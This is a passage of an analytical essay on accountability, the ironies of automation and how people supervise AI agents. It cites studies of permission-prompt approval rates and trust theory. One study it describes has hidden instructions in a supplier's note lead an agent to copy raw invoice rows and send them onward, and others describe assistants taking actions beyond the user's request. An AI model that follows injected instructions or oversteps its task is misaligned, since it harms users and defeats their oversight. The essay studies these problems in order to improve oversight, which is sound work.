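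Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that this approach works in more cases than people expect. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular people failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. An executive could not have predicted which crew would skip which check, but some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. The treasurer's excuse is weak for the same reason if false bank details are a familiar fraud in her line of work.

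He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to name anyone. Its report contains sentences such as "information was not shared", which don't reveal who failed to share it, so readers can't tell which jobs need redesigning. Punishment isn't his main reason for wanting names, and he accepts that some officials deserve to be excused because they had no control over the structure they worked in.

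Thompson admits that the individual faults may still add up to less than the harm. He proposes that organisations appoint specific people to oversee their structure and change it or recommend changes. If those people neglect the job, everybody will know whom to blame next time, although this doesn't help with the harm already done.

Not everyone accepts that there is such a shortfall. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick" and blame them mainly on method. In other work, they distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers: a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The treasurer's case looks fragmented because she, the IT department and the outside firms each contributed something different.

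### A payment that nobody would have made

A void is easier to imagine in a group that votes. Suppose three officials, Ana, Ben and Carla, may pay a supplier only if the goods arrived, the price is right and the supplier is genuine. They vote on each condition and pay if all three pass.

| | Goods arrived | Price right | Supplier genuine | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
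| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Every condition passes, so the money goes out, although all three officials would have refused to send it. None of them reasoned badly or voted dishonestly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) presents it as a general version of a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

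The officials could vote on the payment directly and refuse it unanimously, but their records would still show that all three conditions were met. If the supplier asked which condition it had failed, they could not name one that a majority thought it had failed. In 2002 List and Pettit considered voting rules that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat members equally, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. They proved that no such rule can guarantee that a group's verdicts on linked propositions will be complete and consistent.

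Voting on the conditions may be the more accurate method. Suppose each of three officials is right about each condition 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. One official gets all three conditions right with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. The majority is right about a single condition with a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2 per cent, and about all three nearly 92 per cent of the time. By Raz's test, the officials may do better to follow the result of the vote than their own judgement.

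The procedure looks worse for this particular payment. If each condition had an even chance of holding before anyone looked, a two-to-one vote in its favour makes it 90 per cent likely. The probability that all three hold is then about 73 per cent. That is far higher than the 8 per cent or so each official would have estimated alone, but it still leaves more than one chance in four that the payment is a mistake, so a cautious company would hold the money. Counting votes also discards the reasons behind them. If Carla voted no because she had seen an email with new bank details, her colleagues needed to know that.

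### Can the organisation answer?

Pettit argues that any group with lasting purposes will meet such conflicts and has to resolve them by making its judgements consistent at the level of the group. Its judgements can then differ from those of all its members. He concludes that such groups are agents in their own right. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, he argues that corporations are also fit to be held responsible for what they do, because they are "conversable" agents, roughly ones that others can reason with.

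A company is a better candidate for bearing responsibility than a rulebook, because a customer can complain to it and it can defend its decision, admit that it was wrong or change its policy. Spokespeople and directors speak for the company, but they may be giving its reasons rather than their own. For example, a director can truthfully explain why the company paid a supplier and add that she disagreed.

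In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit gives a practical reason for holding groups responsible as well as individuals. Otherwise people could arrange their work so that they did harm together while none of them was fully responsible for it. His main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left port with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts convicted no individual.

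Critics reply that blaming the organisation lets its members off too easily. Thompson is willing to hold organisations responsible in some way but objects to holding only them responsible, because then all the members are either equally to blame or excused, whatever each of them did. Individuals also have to carry out any reforms, and many of the penalties end up affecting them.

The three officials bear more responsibility than the table suggests. Each knew the rule, voted and could have explained their doubt to the others. If they discussed their votes, they learned that none of them wanted to pay, and they still let the payment go through. They are responsible for that even if the group is too.

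Suppose instead that head office had imposed the rule, and that the officials voted by secret ballot and saw only the totals. Each official saw three majorities in favour and had no way of knowing that the other two would also refuse. It is hard to blame any of them, so any blame would have to fall on the people who chose the rule. If those people tested it carefully and found it more accurate than any single official, there may be nobody to blame. Somebody can still explain why the company used the rule and whether it will keep using it. The group case therefore doesn't show that a decision with nobody to blame for it also has nobody answerable for it.

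Pettit's argument is also not enough to transfer responsibility away from the treasurer. If he is right, her company is responsible for the €60,000 payment, but the company is not the same thing as its payment policy. The company's responsibility does not cancel hers, just as two drivers can both be at fault in a collision.

### Procedures that absorb blame

Some organisations may keep a procedure because nobody can be blamed for its results. In his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies calls such arrangements "accountability sinks". According to the publisher's description in Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), they are systems that delegate decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake.

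Davies's standard illustration, retold in a review on Today in the Markets, is an airline that removes the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles from an overbooked flight. A passenger can complain to the employee who escorts him off, but she didn't set the policy and can't change it. If he manages to call the chief executive, she will tell him that it is company policy. Complaints don't reach anyone who could act on them, and *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024) quotes Davies describing this as a broken line of communication between those who make a decision and those who suffer it.

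The New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) describes a grimmer case. In 1999 the Dutch airline KLM discovered that 440 pet squirrels had arrived on a flight without the right paperwork, and airport staff put them into an industrial shredder. The staff followed the process against all sense, and they must have seen what they were doing. As with Milgram's volunteers, it is hard to argue that they had passed their responsibility on.

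An accountability sink can arise in a household as well as in a large bureaucracy. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* describes a couple who end their quarrels about the dishes by taking alternate weeks. One of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't his or her turn. The rota was a sensible way to divide the work, but it didn't cover illness, and the healthy partner could have washed the dishes at any time.

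Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This seems to excuse the employee at the gate, at least for the policy. She must still answer for escorting the passenger off, but she has a good answer if she can say that the rule is not hers and tell him who can change it. In an accountability sink she can't tell him, because nobody has given her a name or a way to pass the complaint on.

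Davies's law also makes it hard for managers to escape accountability by deliberately creating a sink. Suppose a manager removes her own power to make exceptions, so that she can truthfully tell customers there is nothing she can do. This may protect her very effectively from their anger, and she can no longer change individual decisions. But she could restore the power to make exceptions, so she is accountable for not restoring it.

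It is hard to establish how often managers do this on purpose. In the airline and squirrel cases, procedures produced results that nobody at the scene would defend, but the cases don't show why anyone kept the procedures. Davies says in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that managers create some sinks to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions on an industrial scale. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. One can attribute the disaster to engineers who ignored warnings about the cold, to poor communication between their firm and NASA, to a weaker safety rule at NASA, or to the competition for funds that put pressure on the launch schedule. He thinks all four explanations can be true together, and that there may be no answer to who was "really" to blame.

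That is a good reason to stop looking for a single culprit, but a weaker one for thinking that nobody was answerable, since each of the four explanations involves people who could describe what they decided and why.

### What can pass, and what stays

The arguments from Wolff to Davies support dividing the treasurer's responsibility as follows.

| Part of the decision | Can it leave her? | In the treasurer's case |
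|---|---|---|
| The task | Yes | The agent matches invoices and sends the money |
| First-order judgement (weighing the reasons for a particular act) | Yes, if the procedure does it better than she would | She doesn't reconsider each payment that the policy allows |
| Liability | Yes, but to another person or a company | The company or its insurer bears the loss |
| Choosing the procedure | No | She must justify the €100,000 limit |
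| Keeping it | No, while she has the power to end it | She must justify leaving the limit in place after a warning |
| Correcting it | No, as far as she can change it or report a fault | She must act when she learns that emails can alter bank details |

A procedure can take over the first two only in the sense that she stops doing them. It cannot take over liability, because it has no money and cannot be punished, so rules can only determine who pays.

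Wolff would dispute the second row. He agrees that people can hand over first-order judgement, but thinks they have a continuing duty to exercise it where they can. Raz's argument is more convincing for work like checking invoices, where a simple rule may outperform an experienced person and she gains nothing valuable by deciding each case herself. Wolff's view is stronger where the judgement is itself moral. A treasurer who follows a policy about which suppliers use forced labour, without ever asking what it is based on, has given up a moral judgement, which is more important than the arithmetic given up in checking invoices.

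Pettit would object to treating the last three rows as a matter for individuals alone. A board that votes as Ana, Ben and Carla did can end up choosing a procedure that no director wanted, and Pettit could then say that the company chose it. The directors would still have to explain why they left it in place after seeing the result.

Davies's work poses a harder problem for those rows, which depend on someone having the power to keep or correct a procedure and knowing enough to use it. A new treasurer may inherit a policy that nobody remembers writing, built into software that no one in the company understands. She didn't choose it, and she can't correct faults she has no way to discover. She can still ask for an audit, tell the board that she doesn't understand the system, or refuse to run it. If she has done all of that and the board overrules her, the board is responsible for keeping the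 system.

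## How well people supervise automatic systems (from 1983)

The treasurer can correct the agent, or ask the board to replace it, only if she notices that something has gone wrong. Noticing problems was one part of her work when she paid invoices by hand, but it is most of her job now that the agent pays them. Psychologists had good evidence that people do this kind of job badly long before anyone built an AI agent.

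### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operator. The paper is mainly about industrial plants. She drew on other people's experiments and ran none of her own for it.

She argues that designers who think people are unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they still leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought much about how to help the operator do them. For example, the treasurer's agent can deal with an invoice for forty boxes of printer paper, but the treasurer has to deal with the one for "consultancy, phase 2" that nobody remembers ordering.

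The operator also loses the practice he needs for these tasks. A skilled operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Because such skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching a machine run the plant may handle it like a beginner. He will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsiness. And he usually has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

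Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone never thought about again after passing the exam. People learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants were then relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The treasurer learned what her suppliers' invoices look like by paying thousands of them. A successor who starts after the agent is in place will see twelve a month, all odd, and may never learn what a normal one looks like.

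An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks context. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person answering an alarm has no time for that. This problem is milder for payments, because a €150,000 invoice can usually wait until the afternoon, and Bainbridge says people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. It is worse when someone's agent stops halfway through a long task while she is doing something else, and she wants the work to continue.

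Bainbridge describes a more serious irony in monitoring. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer takes more factors into account than he can, and does so faster, he can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This applies only partly to the treasurer. She can compare one account number with the one on file in a minute, perhaps as well as the agent does, but she can't do it 4,000 times a month, and she doesn't know which payment to check.

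Bainbridge suggests several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Rare faults need alarms, and perhaps alarms on the alarms. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to fix. If the operator has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. She has less faith in making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

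The treasurer could follow the first piece of advice by paying fifty ordinary invoices by hand each month, but this would take up some of the time that the company bought the agent to save. Bainbridge expected this kind of conflict. The last irony she describes is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

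She also thought such jobs were unpleasant. An operator who has lost his skills does work that is "very boring but very responsible", and he may well get the blame when he misses something. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### Looking for things that rarely appear

Bainbridge bases part of her case against human monitors on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1948 vigilance experiments. She cites his 1950 report to show that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concludes that it is "humanly impossible" for people to monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, although somebody must then notice when the alarm is broken.

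In a vigilance experiment the signal is brief, so a person who looks away misses it, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance tasks and the work of radiologists, who examine each image for as long as they like. One might expect the rarity of a signal to matter much less when people have time to look.

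Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start to give up each search sooner.

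The effect was even larger for extremely rare items in a baggage-search game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. The players seemed to adjust to how often each item turned up. So the treasurer might be good at spotting duplicate invoices, which she sees every month, but bad at spotting changed bank details, which she has seen once.

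Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, disputed what such misses show. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2 per cent of the displays contained a tool, the people who could not correct their answers missed 31 per cent of the tools, while those who could missed 10 per cent. Without their corrections the second group would have missed 27 per cent, so they had apparently seen many of the tools, but only after pressing the button for "no tool". With ten people in each group the exact figures are uncertain, though the difference is large.

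If this is right, it matters whether people can take back an approval. Someone who realises half a second after clicking that she has approved deleting a database can't press a key to undo it. If the agent waited a few seconds before carrying out an approved action, she would have a chance to catch her mistake. Making people slow down looks less promising. When Wolfe's group penalised searchers for answering too fast, the searchers still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the searchers may have waited before searching, or that the delay may have been too short.

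Results from laboratory volunteers may also not apply to professionals. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cited a large study in which the rarity of targets did not significantly affect their accuracy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later research in which trained radiologists and American airport screeners missed more of the rare targets, and drivers were less likely to notice hazards that had become rare.

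The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, but only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It was to insert short bursts of searches with many targets and tell people how they had done, and it also produced more false alarms. A company could do something similar by sending its treasurer a few fake invoices now and then and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone makes it fail more often to keep them alert. Fake invoices avoid this danger as long as the treasurer knows that they are a test of her and not errors by the agent.

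Boredom may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff's explanation could also be right, since a person whose mind is wandering is also likely to press the usual button too soon.

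### Relying on the machine's opinion

The volunteers in these experiments searched without help, but a supervisor often knows what the machine has concluded. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine doesn't report. The treasurer shows this bias if she approves an invoice marked "matched" although the letterhead looks wrong, or if she overlooks new bank details because the agent didn't warn her about them.

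*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research that followed Bainbridge's paper. Reliable automation made people complacent, so they monitored it less, and some deferred to its recommendations instead of looking for information themselves. How much they relied on it depended on their trust in it, their workload and how reliable it was. Deferring is sensible in a way. Raz would tell a person to follow a system that does better than she does, and a system that is nearly always right usually does better. But a company that asks her to check the system wants an independent opinion, and she doesn't give one if she only repeats the system's recommendation.

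Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check an AI agent's finished work. They gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily recognised the faults that made the checks fail. They often missed the faults that the checks didn't catch, and were often highly confident when they did. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

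The researchers had already interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described relaxing once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another began checking properly again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A visible failure can restore people's attention, but the €60,000 payment looked like any other paid invoice in the agent's log. The first sign of trouble would probably be the real supplier asking for its money.

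### How people oversee coding agents

Most data on how people supervise AI agents in their everyday work come from programming, where agents spread early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions.

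Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in 5 per cent of its turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) In Anthropic's interpretation, beginners have little need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* played down the difference, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

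An interruption is only weak evidence of careful monitoring. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7 per cent they had already got enough help. These figures don't measure how many serious mistakes users let through. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt it, and people who disliked giving it freedom may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that it studied only its own customers and that the patterns may not apply outside programming.

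People also do more than approve and interrupt. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the result. They also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. That shortcut would not have helped Dissanayake's participants with the silent faults, which passed the checks.

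It is therefore hard to know why someone repeatedly approves the same kind of action. They may have learned to trust the agent. They may also be acting out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. Refusing can be frustrating too. One participant turned down several requests, and when the agent tried another approach, they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

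### Tests with planted dangers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts they saw. The company took this as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepted that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a person who refuses three in a hundred might be stopping every dangerous one or none.

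The same report describes an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Approving it did nothing harmful. In total, 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, and the other 110 got past both.

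Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habit and fatigue are obvious explanations for the drop, and the results on rare targets would lead one to expect something similar. The people who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by working faster and clicking more carelessly. But even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue can hardly explain that, so most of the problem must have been there almost from the start.

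There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent to everyone who supervises an agent. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the result to explain why it was making automatic checking the default, a change that spares its customers interruptions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and they were not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

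Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

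The software developer Simon Willison found the basic result easy to believe. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that frequently asking people to click "OK" will not make them behave safely. He also noted that the automatic check still missed 11 per cent, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's broader security claims.

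In two independent experiments from 2026, people in a similar position stopped far more. In August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those excessive actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions that the task required.

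Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, 12 allowed the assistant to read private messages, and only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a person who didn't ask for $12 travel insurance may still be glad when someone suggests it.

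Yan also had 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The choices were "allow", "ask" and "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to decide on everything. This matters for the rarity argument, because people might be expected to examine fewer prompts more carefully. The comparison isn't quite fair, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a type of action did not see those prompts. Setting the rules may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show that.

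*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the other experiment, which tested requests that seem harmless unless one knows what the agent did earlier. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

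Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. One group of 20 saw an ordinary prompt with a short description and approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. A second group saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3 per cent. A third group also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5 per cent. The last group saw the same facts plus a sentence explaining their combined effect, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. They approved 24.2 per cent.

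Better information seems to have helped considerably, but the typical decision took 33 seconds with the combined statement, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. The statement's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people with the statement approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as people with the log.

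| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to stop | How common it was | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software, asked about every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | Actions that broke the user's rule | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
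| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers told the combined effect | Actions that broke the user's rule | 6 of 12 requests | 75.8% |

People let many bad actions through in all of these experiments, but the share varied widely. Anthropic's testers stopped the smallest share, even though the dangers in their test were supposed to be the clearest. The most likely reason is that they had a coding task to finish and met one bad prompt among many good ones, whereas the other volunteers only had to review requests and saw bad ones often. In both respects, Anthropic's test is closer to normal work with an agent. The independent experiments probably better show how well people can do when they are paying attention and have a reason to be suspicious.

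### Prompts and plans

Anthropic also reported, alongside the 97 per cent figure, that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. The company cites this as evidence that people examine some requests more closely than others. The two figures might suggest, but don't prove, that people supervise well when they judge a whole plan and badly when they judge one command at a time.

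Arithmetic alone could produce much of this gap. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and a user would object to each one 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others. She would then reject the whole plan about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real steps are not independent and real plans vary in length, but the example shows how far apart the two rates can be even if she reads plans and prompts with equal care.

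People also reject plans for reasons other than safety. A developer may reject one because she prefers a different database or has just remembered another requirement, which is little evidence of whether she would notice a dangerous step. Rejecting a plan before the agent starts work is also less disruptive than refusing a command in the middle of a task, which interrupts the work and may leave the agent stuck.

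Another explanation is that a prompt often doesn't contain what a person needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these, people had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reader can't see from the prompt. Hossain's results support this explanation, since people stopped more unsafe requests when they could see more about each one.

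The users who see the prompts are also self-selected. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Many of the most impatient people therefore answer few prompts or none. This makes the 97 per cent somewhat more worrying, because the remaining users have chosen to be asked.

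So the gap is consistent with people paying more attention to plans, but it isn't good evidence that they do. A better test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a prompt for others, then compare how many in each group stopped it. If more people stopped it in the plan, companies would have a reason to ask for approval earlier and less often.

How much this helped the treasurer would depend on what was in the plan. She might well stop the €60,000 payment if the agent showed her a weekly payment plan with a separate list of suppliers whose bank details had changed. If the plan said only "pay the April invoices", it would be no better than the batches she used to sign. If the fraudster's email arrived an hour after she approved the plan, the plan would not include the new account number.

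## Whether a procedure can take the place of trust (from 1986)

A weekly payment plan that listed every supplier with new bank details would help the treasurer only if the list were complete, and the agent would compile that list. She could have a second program check it, but then she would be relying on that program. Each extra procedure makes her depend less on one machine or colleague and more on something else. Whether enough procedures could make trust unnecessary depends partly on what trust is, and moral philosophers had written little about that before the 1980s.

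### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier separated trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Baier thinks people trust someone when they depend on his good will towards them, whereas they can rely on his habits, fear or greed without trusting him. Roughly, people who trust someone accept that he could harm them but don't expect him to.

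People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. In Baier's example, shoppers learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop, but they may have to keep buying there. They can count on new security guards to frighten poisoners away, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. So a procedure can replace trust in a limited way, by giving people another reason to expect safe food. The shoppers no longer need to think well of the other customers, but they now depend on the guards to do their job.

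Baier also analyses trust as entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care, usually with some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good her intentions, because the parents never entrusted the decoration to her. The treasurer could make a similar complaint if she had asked the agent only to pay invoices and it rewrote a supplier's record. It is less clear whether she could sensibly address that complaint to the agent.

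Later philosophers mostly kept Baier's contrast but explained it differently. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will. Richard Holton argued in 1994 that to trust someone is to rely on them from a "participant stance", which means being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they don't. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that to trust someone is to believe she has a commitment and rely on her to meet it. The owner of a vase can demand an apology from a friend who agreed to look after it and carelessly broke it, but not from a shelf that collapsed under it.

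Kelsall also explains trust in terms of commitment, but he leaves out reliance because he thinks reliance cannot explain how people come to trust each other again after a betrayal. If he is right, a procedure can remove the treasurer's need to rely on a colleague without replacing her trust in the colleague.

On Baier's view, the treasurer can't trust her agent unless it can have good will. Karen Jones also connects trust with good will, but leaves room for trust in an artificial agent. She wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Holton's condition looks easier to meet, because people can take the participant stance towards a machine and feel hurt when it fails, even if the feeling makes little sense.

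Hawley's account is the most useful in practice because it focuses on who made the commitment. The agent may produce the sentence "I will flag every change of bank details", but it is doubtful that this commits the agent to anything. If the firm that sells the agent puts the same sentence in a contract, the firm has made a commitment, and the treasurer can hold the firm to it.

### Reliable or trustworthy

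In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", in which it called for the technology to be trustworthy as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this is a mistake. He accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its errors. But in his view it can't betray them, because it feels nothing towards them and they can't hold it responsible for what it does.

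Some theorists would still call this trust, because they define trust as a rational prediction that someone will perform. Ryan replies that such a prediction is only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour without trusting him.

Ryan also objects on practical grounds that calling AI trustworthy treats it as something that can bear responsibility, which makes it easier for those who build and use it to deny theirs. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making system, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying the car acted autonomously. He would require only that AI systems be reliable, and would keep the word "trustworthy" for people and organisations.

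This worry could be justified even if Ryan's theory of trust were wrong. But it is partly a prediction about how people will use a word, and he argues for it without giving evidence that people blame manufacturers less when a product carries the label. A company can also use "reliable" to avoid blame, for instance by telling the treasurer that the agent passed all its tests. If the agent can't answer for a payment, the same people are responsible for it whichever label the company uses.

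Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can trust the company. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) accepts that Hawley's arguments shift the burden of proof to those who disagree with her, and tries to meet that burden with an account based on commitments. On such a view, the treasurer could trust the software firm while only relying on its software.

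Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can trust things that aren't agents. An experienced climber trusts her rope when she stops thinking about whether it will hold and concentrates on the climb. A nervous beginner relies on the rope just as much but doesn't yet trust it. Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. The climber is disposed to accept that the rope will hold and to set aside questions about it, though strong enough evidence can still make her question it.

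Nguyen illustrates the difference with a head-on car crash. Afterwards, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their good will, but could no longer stop worrying about them. As for betrayal, people do say that the ground betrayed them in an earthquake. Nguyen explains that they had made the ground part of how they act, so its failure feels like a failure of their own hands or memory. Nguyen doesn't claim that anyone can morally criticise the ground, and accepts that trust between people also takes other forms.

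In this sense the treasurer can trust her agent, and someone who approves every prompt without reading it probably already does. This kind of trust frees people to think about other things, but it also makes them slow to notice when something no longer deserves it. The Prindle Institute, introducing an interview with Nguyen, adds that it puts people at the mercy of large corporations without them realising how vulnerable they are.

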